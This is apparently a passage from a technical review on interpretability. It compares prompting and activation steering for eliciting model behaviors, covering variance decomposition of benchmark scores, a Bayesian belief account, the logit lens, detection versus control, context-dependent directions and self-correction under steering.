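| Average | 3.097 | 1.980 | 2.538 |

The total variation is the sum of the squared distances between the six scores and the overall average of 2.538:

0.18 + 0.45 + 0.34 + 0.21 + 0.10 + 5.99 = 7.27

For the part due to level, we square the distance between each level's average and 2.538, and count each twice because there are two methods:

2 × (0.442² + 0.492² + 0.933²) = 2.62, or 36%

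For the part due to method, we do the same with the two method averages, and count each three times because there are three levels:

3 × (0.558² + 0.558²) = 1.87, or 26%

The interaction is what remains:

7.27 − 2.62 − 1.87 = 2.78, or 38%

If the method and the type of feature did not interact, DiffMean's score on exact features would be 1.605 + 1.980 − 2.538 = 1.05. Its actual score is 0.09, much lower than you would expect from its average strength and the average difficulty of exact features.

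This calculation uses raw scores, so the part due to level includes how often the unsteered model shows the target. The table repeats the calculation with gains, which exclude that baseline rate, and with RePS in place of DiffMean.

| Methods | Measure | Level | Method | Interaction | Size of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and DiffMean | Score | 36% | 26% | 38% | 2.8 |
| Prompt and DiffMean | Gain | 2% | 39% | 58% | 2.8 |
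| Prompt and RePS | Score | 25% | 39% | 36% | 0.4 |
| Prompt and RePS | Gain | 41% | 31% | 28% | 0.4 |

When gains are used, the share due to level almost disappears for prompting and DiffMean. Exact features are hard for DiffMean but easy for the prompt, so their average gain is close to that of the other levels. The 36% in the first row arises mostly because unsteered answers hardly ever contain exact features. Level matters again in the last row, but this time because gains are largest for exact features, whose scores had the most room to rise.

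Replacing DiffMean with RePS reduces the interaction from 2.8 to 0.4, so most of the original interaction came from using DiffMean, an unsuitable way of building the vector. The interaction's share of the raw scores hardly changes because the other two parts shrink as well, which makes the sizes more informative than the percentages here.

Each combination of method and level has only one score, so the measured interaction also includes any noise. Separating the two would require repeated measurements, for example with new questions and new training examples. If repeated scores for the same combination varied as much as the measured interaction, there would be no reason to believe in a real one.

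SteerEval's three domains are a very rough substitute for repeats. DiffMean scored between 0.05 and 0.14 on exact features in all three domains, so noise can't explain why it fell 0.96 short of the expected score. For RePS, the largest departure from the expected score is only 0.33, while its scores at the middle level range from 2.16 to 3.48 across domains. The interaction that remains with RePS could therefore come from the particular concepts in the benchmark.

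The exact percentages are unreliable as general estimates. One score, DiffMean's 0.09, contributes 82% of the total variation in the first calculation. Each level's score is also an average over 24 concepts, which hides any differences between concepts at the same level. SteerEval has no fine-tuning results, so we can't tell how much adding fine-tuning as a third method would change the percentages.

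### Hard for one vector or hard to control?

Tan et al. and Braun et al. changed the model or the prompts, but they always added one difference-in-means vector at one layer. Some datasets stayed hard to steer across those changes, which is good evidence that they are hard for that kind of vector. This result doesn't show that the behaviors also resist trained vectors, prompts or fine-tuning.

Myopic reward responded to steering differently in two studies. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, it was one of the datasets with low typical steerability, and its questions fell into two groups that responded differently to steering. In the Llama 2 study, it gained more than any other behavior from steering in free text and from prompting in multiple choice.

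## What does a mismatch between methods say about the model's representation?

If a prompt produces a behavior and a steering vector doesn't, the model can do what the behavior requires, unless the prompt supplied missing knowledge. The vector may have failed for any of several reasons, which imply different things about how the model represents the behavior. Cases where steering works and prompting doesn't are also hard to interpret, because steering can put a model into internal states that no prompt produces. Nearly all the evidence concerns prompting and steering, and none of the studies below tested prompting, steering, and fine-tuning on the same behaviors.

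### Why prompting and steering might share their hard cases

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a theoretical reason to expect the same behaviors to be hard for both methods. They describe a model as having some degree of belief in a persona, and they assume that both methods change this belief. Examples of the persona in the prompt act as evidence. Steering changes the prior, which is the belief before any evidence. By Bayes' rule, the two add up:

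log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

The odds of an answer with probability p are p / (1 − p), so log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%. The likelihood ratio measures how much better the persona explains the examples than the model's usual character does. For N examples and a steering strength of m, the equation becomes

log odds = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the starting point, a is the effect of one unit of steering, and γ and α describe how fast the effect of the examples grows. Since α is between 0 and 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

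Suppose a behavior starts at log odds of −6, with a = 3, γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5.

| Steering strength | Examples | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 5% |
| 0 | 4 | −3 | 5% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 50% |

Either method can produce the whole shift of 6, or each can produce half. A researcher who tried only a strength of 1, or only four examples, would see 5% and might conclude that the behavior resists that method.

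On this account, a behavior with low starting odds is hard to elicit with either method. A shift of 4 in log-odds raises a behavior's probability from 12% to 88% if it starts at −2, but only to 12% if it starts at −6.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The model answered yes or no to whether it would say things like "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." They used up to 128 examples and 29 steering strengths, and fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each persona. The fitted equation predicted the results at steering strengths left out of the fitting with an average correlation of 0.98, and with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 on three other models, one with 70 billion parameters. At very large strengths, the equation no longer fit and the answers drifted towards 50–50. On some models, such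 as phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

The equation could fit this well even if different behaviors were hard for each method. Only b affects both methods, while a and γ can vary independently across behaviors. If a is near zero and γ is large, a behavior will resist steering but respond well to examples, and the equation will still fit it. The test also held out steering strengths, not behaviors, so it doesn't show that difficulty under one method predicts difficulty under the other. The most relevant result is that narcissism needed both stronger steering and more examples than the other four personas. This is only one behavior, and Bigelow and colleagues suggest that it was harder because its questions give a weaker signal of the persona.

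They also tested examples, whereas most of the comparisons in earlier sections used instructions. Two of those comparisons suggest that the effects of instructions and vectors don't simply add. In the Llama 2 study, the hallucination prompt raised the score only when combined with the vector, from 0.78 to 0.87. The same shift in log odds without the vector would have raised it from 0.54 to about 0.69. In Heyman and Vandeputte's format tests, a constant vector by itself barely changed Phi-3's success rate (11.9% to 11.6%), but it raised the rate with the instruction from 72.5% to 78.9%. The same shift in log odds would have given about 16% for the vector alone. These figures are averages over different kinds of requests, so the effects need not add exactly even if each request follows the equation.

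### Information that the output step cannot read

A model may contain the information a behavior needs in a form that doesn't affect its next word. The last step of a language model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix of weights, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied this last step to the hidden states of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. He defines the linear accessibility of a concept at a layer as

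A = share of prompts on which the correct token gets the highest score

For example, suppose there are 100 prompts like "Paris is the capital of". If the correct country gets the highest score on 26 of them at layer 22, A is 0.26 at that layer.

Billa also trained a small neural network to correct each hidden state before the output step, to test whether the information was there in some other form. For geography on Gemma-2-2B, the network recovered every answer at its best layer, while the logit lens recovered at most 28%. The hidden states contained the answers, but mostly in a form that the output step could not decode directly.

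Steering generally had larger effects on concepts with higher values of this measure, A. Billa built difference-in-means vectors for 24 concepts, each with two classes of answers, and measured how much steering with these vectors raised the probability of a target token. In five models of up to 8 billion parameters, a concept's highest A at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. Continents had an A of about 0.7, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B. Concepts about odd and even numbers typically had an A below 0.05, and steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01.

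This relationship holds because the output step is roughly linear. The output for h + d is close to the output for h plus the output for d, where h is the original activation and d is the steering vector. If d by itself gives its highest scores to unrelated tokens, adding it won't make the target token much more likely.

Three limits matter when applying this to behaviors such as sycophancy or a pirate's voice:

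- Some of the correlation is close to automatic, because concepts with an A near zero also had steering effects near zero. Among concepts with an A above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, although it was 0.84 or more on three others.
- The concepts were very uniform, with two balanced classes of answers and similar prompts. Across Billa's earlier, more varied set, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. Behaviors in steering benchmarks vary far more than that.
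- Every correct answer was a single token, and there is no single correct token for a pirate's voice.

Steering broad behaviors may not require such close alignment with the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, A was zero for factual concepts through roughly the first three-quarters of the layers, but Bigelow and colleagues steered personas in the same model most effectively at layer 12 of 32. Later layers can evidently turn some changes into output even when the output step couldn't decode them directly.

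A researcher can test this explanation by moving the intervention to a layer where A is higher and building the vector from the same examples. Billa did this with prompts whose answer was London. Steering toward Paris had no effect at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, where A was zero, but at layer 22 the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". If steering still fails to produce a behavior at the best layer for the concept, poor alignment with the output at the original layer was not the main problem.

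### Why detecting a concept does not guarantee steering it

A direction that detects a concept may not work for steering, because detection only requires that examples with and without the concept differ along that direction, while steering requires that later layers use it. Suppose a model's hidden states are near (4, 1) for invented place names and near (0, 0) for real ones, and the later layers use only the second number to determine whether the model admits ignorance. The first number identifies every invented name, but changing it would not affect the answer.

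Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The difference-in-means vector also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model invent answers more often. A direction built from the output weights of words such as "No" and "cannot" was better at making the model decline. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, with a cosine similarity of −0.06.

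For output format, by contrast, prompting and steering agreed. When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped its answer in code-block markers. Galeone and colleagues subtracted the output weights for the code marker from those for an opening brace. The resulting direction distinguished wrapped answers from plain ones, and adding it removed the markers every time. A prompt forbidding the markers also worked every time.

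Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detecting direction and a steering direction does not predict which behaviors steer well. When they built the two directions independently, the cosine was near chance level for both format and invented names. Many nearly perpendicular directions can detect the same concept, so the angle between the steering direction and any one of them means little.

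Other studies support the distinction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) ranked the SAE features of Gemma-2-9B by how much a truth detector relied on them and by how much they affected the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that mattered to both the detector and the answers changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the detector and 1% for random ones. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors, a detector's confidence on a case did not correlate with the effect of steering on that case (r = −0.002).

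Detection also seems to carry over between models better than steering does. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that detectors moved between models from three families kept most of their accuracy, while difference-in-means vectors lost more of their steering effect in most pairs. So finding the same concept in two models doesn't show that the same intervention will work in both.

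A model may not use all the information in its hidden states when it writes. This is why DiffMean could be the best detector in AxBench and still steer poorly. Likewise, a successful detector for a behavior that resists steering shows that the hidden states contain information related to the behavior, but not that the model uses it.

### Different directions in different contexts

A single vector can also fail because the direction that promotes a behavior changes with the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, divide the effect of a small push along a vector into three factors:

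change in the concept's probability ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token. The concept's probability is the total probability of a list of tokens that express it. Pushing along the vector changes every token's logit. Capacity is the standard deviation of these changes, weighted by p, so it measures how much the push affects the output. Alignment is the correlation between the changes and whether each token is on the concept's list. It is positive if the push favors the concept's tokens and negative if it favors others.

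Responsiveness depends on how likely the concept already is. If its tokens have a total probability of q, responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)). This is 0.5 when q is 50%, 0.1 when q is 1%, and 0.01 when q is 0.01%. With the other two factors unchanged, the same vector has one-fiftieth of the effect at 0.01% that it has at 50%.

Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so the same vector promoted a concept in one text and suppressed it in another. The output was sensitive to only about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand, and those directions changed with the context.

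These results may explain why steering had the opposite of its intended effect on some questions in earlier studies. They may also explain why steering tends to be unreliable when directional agreement is low, since agreement will be low if different examples need different directions. This is less of a problem for prompting, because the model recomputes the prompt's effect in each context.

Responsiveness adds another reason why rare words are hard to steer toward. As long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5%. Random vectors showed the same pattern, so the limit seems to come mainly from the context rather than from a bad vector. A prompt that names the word changes the context and can make the word likely without steering, but this is an inference because Shafran and Geva did not test prompts.

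They also restricted linear detectors to directions that affect the output. This improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Part of the original weak steering therefore came from how the detectors were built.

To test for context dependence, a researcher could build a separate vector for each kind of context and try every vector in every context. If each vector works in its own context but fails or reverses in the others, the behavior needs several directions. Raj's two sycophancy vectors provide a small version of this test. Each usually had some effect on the other vector's questions, which suggests that the two kinds of sycophancy partly share a direction.

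### Rules that depend on position or input

Some behaviors might need only one direction, applied at particular places in the text. That would explain why varying the steering strength by token helped so much in Heyman and Vandeputte's format tests.

However, in the same tests, constant vectors applied at every layer, with no variation by token, met 55% of the format requirements on average, which complicates this interpretation. A constant intervention can therefore produce a behavior that depends on position. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model redistributes the vector's effect to the appropriate positions in later layers. Their measurements of sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B fit this. At the steered layer, a constant vector left the hidden states further from those produced by prompting than no steering did, but in later layers it brought them closer.

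A rule can also depend on the input, as with the five types of format instruction that include a detail such as the number of sections. When Heyman and Vandeputte excluded these types, vectors of varying strength at every layer beat prompting on three of the four models. So the mismatch mostly disappeared for the remaining types once the intervention was flexible enough. Training a separate vector for each number of sections would show whether the missing detail fully explains the mismatch for the other five.

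Varying a vector's strength can't correct every kind of failure, because in this method the strength never falls below zero, so it can switch the vector off but not reverse it. A behavior that needs opposite directions in two contexts should therefore benefit from separate vectors but not from varying the strength of one.

### Models that correct themselves during an answer

A steering vector may work at first and then lose its effect because the model returns to the original task. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models 38 practical questions while using SAE features to steer them toward unrelated topics. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started a much better explanation while the steering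 was still on.

For each feature, McKenzie and colleagues chose a steering strength at which first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100 for answering the question. A judge model looked for explicit restarts and scored each attempt. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved in 3.8%. The other four models, one with 2 billion parameters and three with 8 to 27 billion, improved in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Llama-3.3-70B also differed from the other models in training, so the comparison doesn't establish that size caused the difference.

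In one control, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in the matching comparison. So a model can detect the problem from the text of its answer, without being able to detect the steering.

The second control asked why the model stays on topic after a restart. They compared three kinds of text written under the same steering, scored for relevance:

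- 8.7 with no on-topic text before it;
- 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the model's correction;
- 54.5 for the model's own text after it had corrected itself.

Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that counteracts the vector. Setting 26 SAE features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features did not lower it. This suggests internal features contribute, but most recoveries still happened with these 26 set to zero.

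Explicit self-correction is too rare to explain most of the mismatches in earlier sections. It occurred in 3.8% of answers, so even if every recovery turned a steering success into a failure, the success rate would fall by less than four percentage points. Most of the steering studies used smaller models, and the rate for smaller models was less than 1%. However, these figures leave out recoveries without an explicit correction, and steering toward an unrelated topic is easier to recognize as a mistake than steering toward, say, agreeableness.

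Scoring each part of an answer separately would help distinguish self-correction from a weak vector. If the model corrects itself, the behavior should appear early and then fade, while a weak vector should produce little of it anywhere. Another test is to prompt the model to ignore or notice digressions. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track after going off topic raised successful recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. If such an instruction sharply lowers a behavior's steering score, the model can recognize that behavior as a departure from its task.

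### Can a prompt reproduce a steered state?

When steering produces a behavior that prompts don't, the steered state alone doesn't show that the right prompt would work too. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the probability that a steered hidden state exactly matches the state produced by any prompt is zero.

A model accepts only a limited number of prompts, each a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The hidden states they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and earlier work had shown that different prompts almost surely produce different points. Mishra and colleagues show that adding a vector to one of these points almost surely moves it to a point that no prompt produces. This holds for random vectors and for difference-in-means vectors, even though the latter come from the model's own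 hidden states. Someone could choose a vector to force a match at one token, but the states would almost surely differ again at the next.

The theorem is about exact states rather than behavior. Two different states can lead to the same words, so a prompt may still produce the behavior that steering produced. The theorem also leaves open whether a prompt could come very close to a steered state, and it doesn't cover rounding in real models.

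Exact equality is also a strict standard, because by the same reasoning two paraphrases of an instruction almost never produce the same state. Steered and prompted states can still be close. Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors of varying strength at every layer to imitate a sycophancy prompt. From layer 10 onwards in Llama-3.2-3B, the steered states were closer to the prompted ones than the states from equivalent prompts were to each other. Some steering may therefore leave a model in nearly the same state as a prompt does.

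However, imitating the prompt's internal states was not always the best way to get the behavior. In the format tests, vectors of varying strength at one layer met about 35% of requirements when trained to match the prompted states, and 62% when trained only to make successful answers more probable. The better vectors apparently produced the behavior through internal states that differed from the prompted ones.

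Mishra and colleagues use their theorem to object to the belief-updating account, arguing that steering and examples are different mechanisms. The objection is right about exact internal states, but Bigelow and colleagues' equation predicts only the odds of an answer. Two methods can change those odds by the same amount while leaving the model in different internal states.

### What each pattern of results supports

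The table assumes that the researcher has already ruled out ceilings, bad prompts and mistakes by the judge.

| Result | What it supports | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt works, one vector fails | The model can produce the behavior, but this vector doesn't trigger it | That every vector would fail |
| A prompt works, trained constant vectors fail at every layer | A fixed push is probably not enough, perhaps because the behavior varies with context or with a detail of the request | That steering which adapts to the text would fail |
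| Steering works, prompts fail | Some change to the hidden states can cause the behavior | That an untried prompt would work, or that none would |
| A detector works, steering fails | The hidden states contain information related to the behavior | That the model uses this information when it writes |
| Only fine-tuning works | Training taught the model something or removed an obstacle | Which of the two happened |
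| All three work | The behavior is within the model's reach | That the three methods change the same thing inside the model |
| All three fail | The model may lack the ability, or earlier training may block it | That the model has no representation of the behavior |

Only the last row gives much reason to suspect that a representation is missing, and that suspicion needs further evidence. One check is to try to recover the concept with Billa's nonlinear network. If the network fails at every layer, the hidden states probably don't contain the concept in a usable form, although a larger network or better examples might still find it.

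A failed steering vector is much weaker evidence about what a model represents. Gemma-2-2B answered 60% of the geography prompts correctly, even though steering at its middle layer had no effect on geography. From the steering result alone, a researcher might have wrongly concluded that the model doesn't represent facts such as which country has Paris as its capital.
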